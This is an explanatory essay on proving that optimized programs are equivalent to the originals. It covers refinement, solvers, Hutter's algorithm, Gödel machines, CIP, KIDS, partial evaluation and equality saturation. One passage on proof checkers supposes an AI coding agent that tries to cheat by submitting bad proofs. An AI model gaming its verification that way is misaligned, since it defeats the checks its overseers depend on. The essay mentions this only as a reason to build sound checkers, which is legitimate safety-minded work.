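# Proving that an optimized program behaves the same, and what this means for self-improving systems

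## What does it mean to prove that one program can replace another?

Two programs are equivalent when they behave the same on every input. Engineers care about equivalence mostly because they want to replace a slow program with a faster one without changing anything else. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, make such replacements constantly. Programmers make them by hand, and AI coding agents now make them too. The usual check is to run both programs on some inputs and compare the results. A proof of equivalence is a stronger check because it covers every input and a computer can verify each step.

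A replacement program f′ is equivalent to an existing program f if f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) set AI agents the task of writing a faster f′ and proving that it is equivalent to f. The existing program serves as the reference program, meaning that it defines what the new one must do. Nobody has to write a separate specification, but f′ has to reproduce any bugs in f.

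### Behaviour, specification, refinement

The claim that two programs behave the same means little until someone defines what counts as behaviour. A formal semantics does this by mathematically defining the possible behaviours of each program in a language. Observable behaviour is the part that, under this definition, the program's users can detect. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, a page about a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof, gives a typical list: whether the program stops, whether it stops normally or on an error, every call to an input or output function, and every access to variables that may stand for hardware devices. The list does not include execution time or memory use.

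An equivalence proof doesn't establish how fast the replacement runs. A replacement that runs a thousand times slower can still be equivalent, so evidence that it is faster has to be gathered separately, usually by timing it. Ye and colleagues state the goal as minimizing the running time on a chosen workload, subject to a proof that f = f′, so the proof covers only the equivalence and not the running time.

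The choice of definition also matters. Lopes and Monteiro, in *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs*, use partial equivalence, which means that if two programs start in the same state and both finish, they finish in the same observable state. Under this definition, a program that never finishes is equivalent to every program, because it has no final state that could differ.

Strict equality is sometimes too strong a requirement. The C language leaves the order of evaluation open in some expressions, so one source program can have several permitted behaviours, and the compiler picks one. C also has undefined behaviour, cases in which the language places no requirement on the program, so a compiler may choose any outcome. Refinement allows for this freedom by requiring the new program to do only what the old program or a specification allowed. A specification is a formal description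 of which behaviours are acceptable. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives a version of refinement for compilers, in which every behaviour of the compiled code must be a possible behaviour of the source program if the source program can never go wrong. In Leroy's example, the source program divides by zero and then ignores the result. The compiler may delete the division, so the compiled program no longer crashes.

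### A multiplication and a division

An optimizer might replace x\*2 by x+x, where x is a 32-bit signed integer (a whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647). We can prove this is correct because the two expressions are equal for all whole numbers, so they stay equal when the machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the result. The replacement is also valid in C, where signed overflow is undefined behaviour, because both expressions overflow for exactly the same values of x.

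Suppose an optimizer replaces x/2 with x>>1, an arithmetic right shift. The shift moves every binary digit one place to the right and fills the gap on the left with a copy of the sign bit, much as dropping the last digit of a decimal number divides it by ten. The replacement is tempting because division is slow. Godbolt (2025) points out in *Division* that an addition takes one cycle on a typical x86 processor, while a division can take up to a hundred on older models.

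In C, x/2 and x>>1 give the same result for all 2,147,483,648 non-negative values of a 32-bit signed integer, but they differ at x = −1. Tests on 7 and 1,000,000 would miss the difference, because both expressions give 3 and 500,000. Division rounds toward zero, so −1/2 gives 0. The shift rounds toward minus infinity. −1 is stored as thirty-two ones, and shifting in another one leaves the bits unchanged, so the result is −1. Raymond Chen (2005) used this case to warn Windows programmers in *When is x/2 different from x>>1?*. Steele (1976) had already complained in *Arithmetic Shifting Considered Harmful* that people had been rediscovering the difference for more than a decade.

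The shift gives the wrong answer for −1 and every other odd negative number, which makes 1,073,741,824 inputs, a quarter of the whole range. A test suite with a million non-negative values misses all of them. So does a suite whose only negative values are −2, −100 and −4096, because the shift is right for even numbers. Random draws from the full range would do far better here, since each has a one in four chance of exposing the error, but they would almost certainly miss a mistake that affected only one input in a billion billion.

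A correct replacement exists. For division by 512, Godbolt shows the compiler adding 511 to negative numbers before it shifts; for division by 2 the correction is to add 1. The proof for negative x needs two cases:

- If x = 2k, the program shifts 2k+1 and gets k, which is x/2.
- If x = 2k+1, it shifts 2k+2 and gets k+1. The exact half is k+½, and rounding a negative number toward zero also gives k+1.

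Adding 1 to a negative number cannot overflow, and non-negative numbers need no correction, so this short argument covers all of the more than four billion possible inputs.

The bare shift is also a valid replacement if x is guaranteed never to be negative. In the general form, which Ye and colleagues describe, one proves that f(x) = g(x) whenever a condition P(x) holds, then either relies on callers to respect P or tests P on each call and falls back on f when it fails. The version with the test equals f on every input, but the test adds work to each call.

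If two programs take a single 32-bit input, one can prove that they behave the same by testing every possible value, since a modern machine gets through 4.3 billion cases quickly. But two 64-bit inputs allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, which is too many to test, and a function that accepts lists of any length has infinitely many inputs. Relying on expert programmers is no substitute for proof. CompCert's page cites a 1995 report in which the makers of Nullstone, a commercial test suite, found defects in integer division in twelve of the twenty compilers they examined.

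### Solvers, checkers and the trusted base

People rarely write such proofs by hand. For small pieces of code, they can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides logical formulas over bit-vectors, arrays and arithmetic. They ask the solver for an input on which the two pieces of code give different results. For x/2 and x>>1, where x is a signed 32-bit integer, it returns a counterexample such as −1. For x\*2 and x+x, it reports that no such input exists, so the two are equivalent.

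Solvers work without help but only in restricted logics. Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024) contrasts them with proof assistants such as Coq, where the logic can express far more but finding a proof is only partly automatic. Checking a finished proof is fully automatic for both. In a proof assistant, a small program called a proof checker mechanically verifies each step. This matters for AI-written code because, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem is the right one, the checker rejects bad proofs even if the agent searching for a proof is unreliable or trying to cheat.

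The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running machine. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to John Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. According to the survey, the base includes the formal models of parts such as the processor, the parts nobody has modelled (often the operating system), and the proof tools. Ye and colleagues ran their experiments in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The checker verifies that f and f′ are equal in Lean's logic, but whether the compiled executables also agree depends on Lean's compiler and runtime system, which the experimenters trust.

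The semantics is also part of the trusted base, as the multiplication example shows. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, translates programs into an intermediate language with a special value called undef, which can stand for any value. Each use of undef may yield a different one. If x is undef, x\*2 is always even, but x+x reads x twice and may be odd. In that language, replacing x\*2 with x+x is therefore wrong unless the optimizer knows that x is an ordinary number. LLVM's manual now discourages undef, but LLVM still needs it. The division example also assumes that the shift copies the sign bit. GCC, another common compiler, documents that its shift does this.

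### Undecidability, and why it leaves room for proofs

No tool can settle every question of this kind. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. Equivalence is also undecidable. Given any program a, let f(n) be 1 if a halts within n steps and 0 otherwise, and let g(n) always be 0. Both f and g are easy to write and always finish, and they are equivalent exactly when a never halts. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

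Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that answers correctly about every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular pair, such as x/2 and the corrected shift. Loop-free code on fixed-width integers has finitely many inputs, so equivalence is always decidable there, though deciding it can be slow. Loops are harder but often manageable. For example, Lopes and Monteiro take two loops that apply the same unknown function N times, one counting up and the other down. They rewrite each loop as a recurrence and find that the solutions coincide, which proves the programs partially equivalent for every N and every function.

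Automatic equivalence checkers are incomplete. As Leroy notes, such a checker has to answer "no" whenever it cannot establish a "yes", so it will reject some correct replacements. Better engineering cannot remove the problem entirely. If every equivalent pair of always-halting programs had a proof in some sound system, one could decide equivalence for these programs by searching for a proof and a counterexample in parallel, but that problem is undecidable. In practice, Ye and colleagues observe, an agent whose proof attempt fails does not learn whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is merely unfinished. But an optimizer can choose which rewrites to attempt, so it can drop one that it cannot prove correct and try another.

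### Three kinds of change

The program being replaced may also be part of the system that proposes the replacement. In proof-gated self-modification, a system changes its own code only after it has proved a required theorem about the change. The best-known example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Each proposed change comes with a proof, and if the proof checker rejects the change, the old code keeps running. The required theorem largely determines which changes the system can make. If the theorem is f = f′, the system can become faster or use less memory, but its answers can never change. A weaker theorem allows more changes, provided that it can be stated and proved.

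A system might want to make three kinds of change to itself, and they stand very differently towards proof.

The corrected shift is a change that makes a program faster but keeps its behaviour the same. For such a change, the old program defines what the new one must do on every input, so the theorem to prove is known before anyone starts work.

A new program can also replace an old one if it behaves differently but still meets a specification. Suppose that the callers of x/2 need only some whole number within ½ of the exact half. For x = −1 the exact half is −0.5, so 0 and −1 are both acceptable, and the bare shift is a legitimate replacement even though it is not equivalent to x/2. The refinement calculus deals with replacements of this kind. They can still be proved correct, but someone has to write the specification first, and the new program may drop any behaviour they forget to include.

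**A change in learned competence** is a change in ability that comes from trained parameters, not from code written to a specification. A retrained image classifier may recognize more birds than before, but it does so by giving different answers, so equivalence is not the property to prove. There is also no specification for it to refine, because nobody has a formal description of which arrays of pixels show a sparrow. Engineers instead measure accuracy on a set of test images, which is the same kind of evidence as the tests on non-negative inputs that the faulty shift passed.

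Machine-checked proofs that an optimization preserves a program's behavior now exist for individual rewrites and for most of a working C compiler. There are almost no proofs that a retrained model is better than its predecessor. The obvious reason may be that we lack a specification of what "better" means. Would a good specification be enough, or does something else about learned skill make these proofs rare?

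## Why did designers of proof-based self-improvers treat speedups as the easy case?

In 1973 Leonid Levin published universal search, also called Levin search, a method that finds a fast program for a problem without anyone having to write it. It works on inversion problems, where the task is to find some y for which g(y) = x, given a function g and a value x. In factoring, g multiplies two numbers and x is their product. Anyone can quickly check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, without knowing anything about the program that produced them.

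Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the total time, so shorter programs get more. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version for an ordinary sequential computer. It works in rounds, with a budget of t steps that starts at 2 and doubles each round. Each round runs every program of length l ≤ log₂ t for t·2^(−l) steps. If no program's code is the beginning of another's, each round stays within its budget, and all the rounds together take less than twice the last budget.

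So if some l-bit program solves the problem in a given time, including the check, Levin search needs roughly 2^l times as long. This factor doesn't depend on x, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant. But for a program of only 25 bytes, that constant is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

Levin search also depends on a fast way to check answers. For the product of two n×n matrices, the best check that Marcus Hutter knew of took about n^2.81 steps, about as many as the fast multiplication method he cites. For such problems, it would be better to know in advance that the program is correct.

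### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the check on each answer with a proof about the program. The user supplies a reference program p\*, or a formal specification of a function, together with an input x. Hutter's algorithm, M, then runs three processes at once:

- Process A gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, in order of length, and looks for those that end in a particular kind of theorem: that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input, and that p never takes more than t(y) steps on an input y. When it finds one, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
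- Process B also gets 10%. It takes the pairs on the list and computes t(x), the bound for the input at hand. Whenever a bound comes out lower than the best so far, B records the program as the current favourite.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current favourite for 1 step, then starts again with whatever is the favourite by then and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until a run finishes. It prints the result and stops everything.

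C starts with the reference program, p\*, and every other program it runs is provably equivalent to p\*, so the printed answer is right as long as the formal system is sound. A looks for a theorem that covers speed as well as behaviour. Hutter requires a proven upper limit on the number of steps, counted on an abstract machine, whereas Ye and colleagues' agents prove only f = f′ and time the result.

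Hutter shows that M's running time on x is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_tp(x) + c_p

where p is any program with a suitable proof, t_p(x) is its proven time bound, and time_tp(x) is the time it takes to compute that bound. M's designer doesn't have to know p, its bound or the proof.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its runs double in length, so the first run long enough for p takes at most 2·t_p(x) steps, and all the shorter runs before it together take fewer than 2·t_p(x). The total is at most 4·t_p(x) steps. Because C gets only four fifths of the machine's time, these steps take at most 5·t_p(x) units of time.

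The term d_p·time_tp(x) accounts for process B, which divides its time among the pairs on the list as Levin search does. Each pair gets a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)), where l(p) and l(t_p) are the lengths in bits of the program and of the rule for its time bound. B runs at a tenth of full speed, which multiplies its running time by 10. If C is in the middle of a run when B finds the good bound, that run can increase the total by another factor of 4. Together these give d_p = 40·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)). The time bounds are often simple formulas in the size of the input, so time_tp(x) tends to be small.

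The constant c_p accounts for the time spent on process A. If the proof about p is l bits long, there are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to that length, and checking one takes on the order of l² steps. With the same factors of 10 and 4, this gives c_p = 40·2^(l+1)·O(l²).

A 1,000-bit proof takes up 125 bytes, about as much as a longish English sentence. For such a proof, 40·2¹⁰⁰¹ is roughly 10³⁰³, and the l² factor multiplies that by a million. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 10²⁸⁵ seconds for the exponential factor alone, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

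Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". He points out that c_p doesn't grow with x, so the speedup outweighs it on large enough problems. If people run M repeatedly, process A can also resume its search through the proofs where it left off, so c_p is added only once. But the problems would have to be enormous. The standard method for multiplying n×n matrices takes n²(2n−1) steps, and it doesn't reach 10³⁰³ steps until the matrices have about 10¹⁰¹ rows. Until process A finds a replacement, C runs the old program, restarts included, so M takes up to five times as long as the old program on any problem of practical size.

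Chedid claims to remove the exponential constant by merging the three processes into one search with a running time of O(l²)·t_p(x). This doesn't seem to work, because Chedid assumes that the search stops once its budget reaches t_p(x), but the algorithm can't finish writing an l-bit proof until its budget is at least l·2^l. For 1,000 bits that is about 10³⁰⁴ steps, so the exponential constant remains. A smarter proof search would help more, and Hutter suggests replacing brute force with real theorem provers.

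### What the proof requirement leaves out

Hutter's title describes his algorithm as the fastest, which seems to contradict Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, published in 1967. Blum showed that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

Hutter avoids the contradiction by comparing M only with programs for which the formal system proves both correctness and a time bound. If p\* computes one of Blum's functions, there is a program much faster than M, but the system has no proof that this program is correct and meets a comparably good bound that is quick to compute, so M does not use it. The restriction makes it possible to speak of a best program, but it excludes some real speedups.

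Hutter thinks that little is usually lost by requiring proofs. When people invent an algorithm for a combinatorial puzzle or for the digits of π, they normally prove that it works and often prove a good time bound. Numerical methods with a guaranteed precision also meet the requirement. Some programs provably give the right answer but have no good time bound that is easy to compute. Hutter's example is programs for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One can then use the program's actual running time as the bound, but the factor of 5 becomes 5 + d_p, which is huge.

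"For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all," Hutter writes. Without a formal statement of the right outputs, Process A has no theorem to look for. This is one reason speedups look easy to handle with proofs. The old code already defines the correct outputs, and a better program is one that produces them in fewer steps.

### The Gödel machine

M can speed up any program it is given, but it never gets better at looking for proofs, because process A always works through the same list in the same order. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) removed this limit by making the proof searcher part of the program it may rewrite.

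A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver can be any program that acts in an environment and receives rewards. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites of the machine's software, along with proofs about them. A rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher, but it cannot change the hardware or a few variables that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

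To prove anything about a rewrite, the searcher needs axioms. Schmidhuber's axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's state, what resources each instruction uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, and what state the machine starts in, including its own code. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying an inference rule, so the proof can't contain an invalid step.

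The last axioms define the utility function, which states what the machine is for. Schmidhuber's standard example is

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T, given its state s and the state of the environment Env. Computing takes time, and time is limited, so the cost of searching for proofs counts too. This differs from Hutter's bound, where a constant of 10³⁰³ steps disappears as soon as one considers only how the running time grows.

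The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved the target theorem, which has the form

u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The theorem specifies a particular moment, t₁, because checking the proof also takes time, and the machine makes sure that t₁ has not passed before it switches. If it doesn't switch, the old software keeps running and searching, and might find a better rewrite an hour later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search would otherwise have found. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. It is optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial search method. The theorem is hard to prove because it isn't enough for a rewrite to be better than the present code.

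This requirement differs from f = f′. It doesn't refer to the old program's outputs or to a specification of them, so in principle a Gödel machine could change its behaviour completely. The design is still used in theoretical work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the same comparison for a formal model of introspective self-improvement, in which somebody outside the system supplies the axioms and the utility function as read-only data.

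### Doubling the speed of a subroutine

In discussing how hard target theorems are to prove, Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. He argues that it may be easy to prove this rewrite worthwhile, since installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, "no matter what is the precise utility of the switch". The proof only has to establish which of two expected utilities is higher, without computing either.

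This is a dominance argument: one option is at least as good as another however the unknown facts turn out. Say that the rewrite takes a million steps to install and that the old subroutine would have used 10¹² steps over the rest of the machine's life. The new one does the same work in half as many, so the machine gains nearly 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Nobody needs to predict how much reward those steps will bring. Schmidhuber gives the example in a single sentence and doesn't write out the proof, which would need at least these premises:

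- The new subroutine returns the same results as the old one on every input that it will receive.
- It really takes half the time on this hardware, and the hardware axioms are accurate enough to show it.
- The machine will live long enough, and use the subroutine often enough, to recover the cost of installing it. If installation takes c steps, the old subroutine must have had more than 2c steps of work ahead of it.
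- Extra computing time never lowers the expected reward and has some chance of raising it. An environment that punishes early answers would break this premise.
- Switching now doesn't rule out something better later. If the searcher was about to find a threefold speedup, it must still be able to find and install it after the twofold one.

The equivalence and the halved running time are facts about code and hardware, which the machine's designers can describe exactly. They can also describe exactly how long the rewrite takes to install, though not how long the machine will keep running. The claim that extra time does no harm concerns the outside world, but it is far weaker than a forecast of rewards. Equivalence also helps with the worry about later rewrites, because a searcher that does the same things sooner will still find the same candidates, as long as those candidates don't depend on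 what time it is.

In Schmidhuber's example of a change in behaviour, by contrast, an agent that wants to avoid hunger has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should rewrite its plans and leave for the supermarket at once, even if it has no time to work out the best route. The proof is short, but it rests on axioms about shops, fridges and hunger. If the supermarket closes early that day, the proof is still valid but the agent goes hungry. A faster subroutine would still be just as fast, because its speed doesn't depend on the shops.

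So Schmidhuber had good grounds for treating speedups as easy to justify. Finding the proof is harder, though, and each speedup may bring only a modest gain. His initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search, applied to programs that write proofs. With K possible instructions, a proof-writing program of l instructions gets a fraction K^(−l) of the search time. For 32 instructions and a program 40 instructions long, the search is slower by a factor of 32⁴⁰, again about 10⁶⁰. Doubling the speed of the whole search halves the wait, or lets the machine reach programs one bit longer in the same time. Choosing among 32 instructions takes five bits, so the speed must double five times for the machine to reach programs one instruction longer.

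Schmidhuber hoped the machine would find much larger improvements to its searcher. He complains that Hutter's algorithm will always be slowed by constant factors, typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because nothing can modify its theorem prover, while a Gödel machine could remove such slowdowns by proving that a change to its searcher is worthwhile. This is true in principle, but the machine has to find its first proof with the slow searcher it started with.

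### The objection from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem exempts only trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do. Critics took this to mean that a Gödel machine could prove the usefulness of only trivial improvements.

Schmidhuber replies that "trivial" in Rice's sense has little to do with what scientists find trivial, and that much of the computer science literature proves theorems that are trivial by Rice's standard. He adds that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, while only a limited number of events can occur in a Gödel machine's limited life. If a rewrite's usefulness is undecidable, the machine skips it and keeps searching. He says people can't prove that such a rewrite is useful either.

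The reply meets the objection as stated, since the machine only has to find some rewrites for which a proof exists. The point about a limited life is weaker than it sounds. It turns an undecidable question into a finite one, but a machine that interacts with the world for years faces far more possible histories than anyone could check one by one. Schmidhuber concedes that a realistic Gödel machine can't benefit from rewrites that it can't prove useful within its time and memory. He also grants that for some environments and utility functions, it will never prove a target theorem. He says we usually don't know in advance which case a given machine is in.

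### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation. He described its state in October 2013 in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview conducted and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

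Steunebrink had built Sleight, a virtual machine whose running programs can read and change their own source code, variables and call stack. Sleight divides execution into very small blocks and allows interruptions between them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself or another process. A program can easily cripple itself by modifying itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

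The design also had to give the machine a definite semantics, because without one there is nothing to prove theorems about. Earlier reflective languages were modeled as an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below and open to modification. Steunebrink objected that the meaning of a program in such a tower is circular or has no foundation. Sleight imitates the tower with a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states.

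He thought the technical problem of letting the system inspect itself at any moment was solved, but the part that would make it a Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding Sleight's semantics inside a program running on Sleight, to supply the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they would have to reason about code that was running at the time, with limited resources, and that included the prover itself. He said that Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, might be another obstacle. In the interview, he reported no rewrite that the system had proved useful and then carried out.

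Even then, Steunebrink was hedging with a second project on systems that grow under supervision and occasional tests, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the proof for each update with statistical evidence. Schmidhuber ends his own paper with a practical question for anyone who keeps the proofs: which generally useful theorems should the designers add as axioms, so that the first searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch? For speedups, the obvious candidates are program rewrites that somebody has already proved correct.

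## Can programs be improved automatically by rewrites known to be correct?

Collections of correct rewrites are much older than the Gödel machine. In the 1970s John Darlington and Rod Burstall, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted programmers to write each program as clearly as possible and leave its speed for later. Darlington's *An Experimental Program Transformation and Synthesis System* describes the second stage, in which a person or a machine makes the program efficient by applying transformations that preserve its meaning. This approach became known as transformational programming. If every transformation is correct, the final program is equivalent to the original, without the need for a separate proof.

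*A system which automatically improves programs* (Darlington and Burstall, 1976) describes an early attempt that used four main transformations: removing recursion (functions that call themselves), merging loops and eliminating repeated calculations, replacing procedure calls with the procedures' own code, and overwriting list cells that the program no longer needs. According to *A Survey of Program Transformation* (Madden, 1994), Darlington had already automated much of this in his thesis. His thesis system compared programs with stored patterns of recursion and substituted a faster form when one matched. It could only make improvements that somebody had already put into the patterns.

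Burstall and Darlington, in *A Transformation System for Developing Recursive Programs*, replaced the patterns in 1977 with a few small rules for changing how a program's functions call one another. In Madden's version there are six:

- **Define** a new function in terms of existing ones.
- **Instantiate** an equation, for example by setting n = 0.
- **Unfold** a call, replacing it with the body of the function.
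- **Fold** an expression that matches a function's body, replacing it with a call.
- **Abstract** parts of an expression by giving them names.
- **Apply a law**, such as x + y = y + x.

### Deriving a faster Fibonacci program

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, which gives a clear but slow program:

fib(0) = 1, fib(1) = 1, fib(n+2) = fib(n+1) + fib(n)

To compute fib(30), the recursive program calls fib(29) and fib(28), but fib(29) calls fib(28) again, and this repetition compounds as the recursion goes deeper. Computing fib(n) takes 2·fib(n) − 1 calls, so fib(30), which is 1,346,269, takes 2,692,537 calls.

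Madden works through the derivation of a better program:

1. Define a function that returns two neighbouring values as a pair: fibtup(n) = (fib(n+1), fib(n)).
2. Instantiate it at 0 and unfold: fibtup(0) = (1, 1).
3. Instantiate it at n+1 and unfold fib(n+2): fibtup(n+1) = (fib(n+1) + fib(n), fib(n+1)).
4. Abstract: fibtup(n+1) = (u+v, u), where (u, v) = (fib(n+1), fib(n)).
5. Fold, because the last pair is the body of fibtup(n): fibtup(n+1) = (u+v, u), where (u, v) = fibtup(n).

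The same unfolding, abstraction and folding turn the original equation into fib(n+2) = u+v, where (u, v) = fibtup(n). Now fib(30) calls fibtup(28), which calls fibtup(27), and so on down to fibtup(0), for a total of 30 calls.

The system can do steps 2 to 5 once the user has told it which cases to work out. It finds the abstraction in step 4 itself. When an attempt to fold fails, it detects that the expression contains all the necessary pieces and rearranges them, which Madden calls forced folding. But the user has to supply step 1, which researchers called the eureka step. The definition rule permits any new function, and nothing in the rules suggests that a pair would help.

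### A fold that never terminates

The fold rule can turn a working program into one that never terminates, as Madden illustrates with the function id(x) = x. The right-hand side matches the body of id, so the rule allows a fold that gives id(x) = id(x). This equation is true, but as a program it calls itself forever.

The fold replaced x with a call to id, which equaled x under id's old definition. But the new definition replaces the old one, so id now calls itself. The rules therefore guarantee only partial correctness, which means that if the new program finishes, its answer is right. Lopes and Monteiro's partial equivalence has the same limitation.

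Some later systems closed the loophole by requiring at least as many unfolds as folds. The derivation of fibtup(n+1) meets this requirement because it has one of each, but the faulty derivation fails it because it has a fold and no unfold.

In the mid-1990s David Sands proved a more general result, the improvement theorem. Suppose a function f has the body e, and someone transforms e into e′. If e′ gives the same results as e and never needs more function calls, whatever program surrounds it, then replacing e with e′ gives a new f that returns the same results, finishes whenever the old one did, and needs no more calls. When e and e′ are compared, any calls to f inside them still use the old definition.

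For a simple language that evaluates arguments first, the theorem follows by a short induction on the number of calls. If the old f takes k calls on some input, including the call to f itself, then its body takes k−1 and e′ takes at most k−1. Any call to f inside e′ therefore takes fewer than k. If the new f behaves correctly whenever the old f takes fewer than k calls, it also behaves correctly on this input. It can't run forever, because the count falls with each nested call to f and can't go below zero. With id, the old body x takes no calls and the new body id(x) takes one, so the theorem doesn't apply. The condition covers the whole new body, so a fold may add a call if an earlier unfold has removed one.

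Sands's theorem also covers languages in which functions can take other functions as arguments, and languages that delay calculations until the result is needed. Unusually, it guarantees improvement as well as equivalence, although improvement is measured in function calls rather than running time.

### What CIP and KIDS left to people

Friedrich Bauer and Klaus Samelson started the CIP (computer-aided, intuition-guided programming) project in Munich in 1975. *Formal program construction by transformations* (Bauer, Möller and colleagues, 1989) describes the project's method of deriving a program from a formal specification in small, controlled steps. The project's software, CIP-S, carried out the steps, kept a catalogue of rules and recorded each derivation. It also helped to simplify the conditions under which a rule was valid, but the user chose the rules and had to prove any conditions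 that remained.

The group also used its method on its own tools. *The Munich Project CIP* (1988) contains a formal specification of the core of CIP-S and derivations of its more interesting routines. Boiten, van den Brand and colleagues report in *Ustopia Requirements* (1991) that the group derived the core with an earlier prototype of the system. So one transformation system helped produce its successor, with people making the choices. Boiten and colleagues also report that people elsewhere usually did transformational programming with pen and paper, often "cheating on essential details".

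KIDS, a system from the Kestrel Institute in California, automated more of the process. Its user supplied a specification, along with definitions and laws about the problem, and chose a general kind of algorithm from a menu. The user then pointed at parts of the program and selected optimizations for them, which the system carried out using more than 500 inference rules.

Smith (1990), in *KIDS*, demonstrates such rewrites on the problem of placing k queens on a k×k chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The first program took about an hour to find all 92 solutions for eight queens because it kept rechecking the whole board. KIDS then changed the program to keep sets of free rows and occupied diagonals, updated after each move. Every square on a rising diagonal has the same difference between its row and column numbers, so one number identifies the diagonal. KIDS derived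 that this number always lies between 1−k and k−1, so a string of bits could store the set. The work for each partial placement fell from the order of k² steps to a constant, and the final program took less than a second. However, this speedup is measured against KIDS's own unoptimized program, which is a weak baseline.

The user made 16 high-level decisions, and the system applied hundreds of small rules to carry them out. This took about 15 minutes, not counting the time spent writing the definitions and laws about queens. Some data structure choices also needed manual work. Smith thought KIDS might eventually do the whole derivation by itself, because nearly all its search algorithms went through the same sequence of optimizations.

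Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project* reports that the system remained active until 2001 and produced dozens of programs, including airlift schedulers for the US Air Force that ran orders of magnitude faster than comparable handwritten code. But Smith said that coverage of ordinary software was one of the system's weakest points. He wanted to use KIDS to develop itself, but said it first needed much more general programming knowledge.

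### Specializing the specializer

KIDS also used partial evaluation, which specializes a program when some of its inputs are known in advance. The following program raises x to the power n:

power(0, x) = 1, power(n+1, x) = x · power(n, x)

If n is always 3, a specializer can unfold the calls and leave only x·x·x. In general, a specializer, traditionally named mix, takes a program p and its known input s, and produces a program that needs only the remaining input d:

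mix(p, s)(d) = p(s, d)

In the 1970s Yoshihiko Futamura worked out what follows if p is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter int has two inputs, a source program and that program's data, so mix can treat the source program as the known one. The specializer has two inputs as well, so it can also specialize itself. This gives the three Futamura projections:

1. mix(int, source) does the same as the source program without interpreting it each time. It is a compiled program.
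2. mix(mix, int) takes a source program and returns mix(int, source). It is a compiler.
3. mix(mix, mix) takes an interpreter and returns mix(mix, int). It is a compiler generator.

Neil Jones and colleagues in Copenhagen got all three Futamura projections to work with a real specializer, mix, in the mid-1980s. Here a program improves itself through correct steps, but the process soon stops, because giving mix to the compiler generator produces mix(mix, mix), which is the compiler generator again.

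The equation for mix doesn't guarantee any speedup either. A specializer could store s next to p and run p on both inputs. It would satisfy the equation, but its "compiled" programs would just be the interpreter and the source code in one package. A useful specializer has to unfold calls, and it needs a rule for when to stop. If x is known and n isn't, it could unfold power forever.

### Keeping every version at once

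The order of rewrites can decide how good the result is. Suppose an optimizer works on (a\*2)/2, where a is a whole number of unlimited size, and has two correct rules:

- x\*2 = x<<1, where the left shift is cheaper than the multiplication
- (x\*y)/y = x, if y isn't zero

Applying the first rule first gives `(a<<1)/2`, which the second rule no longer matches. Starting with the second rule would have given `a`.

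Equality saturation, which Ross Tate and colleagues introduced in 2009, removes the need to choose an order for the rewrites because the optimizer keeps every old form. It stores expressions in an e-graph, which groups expressions known to be equal. Each operation in the e-graph refers to these groups instead of particular expressions. In the example, the first rule puts a<<1 into the same group as a\*2. Because a\*2 is still there, the second rule matches too and puts a into the group of the whole expression. The optimizer continues until no rule adds anything new or it reaches a limit. It then uses a cost model, which predicts how long code will take without running it, to pick the form predicted to run fastest. In 2021, Max Willsey and colleagues published egg, a fast and widely used library for equality saturation. egg can also output the chain of rewrites that connects the original to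 the chosen form, so that another program can check it.

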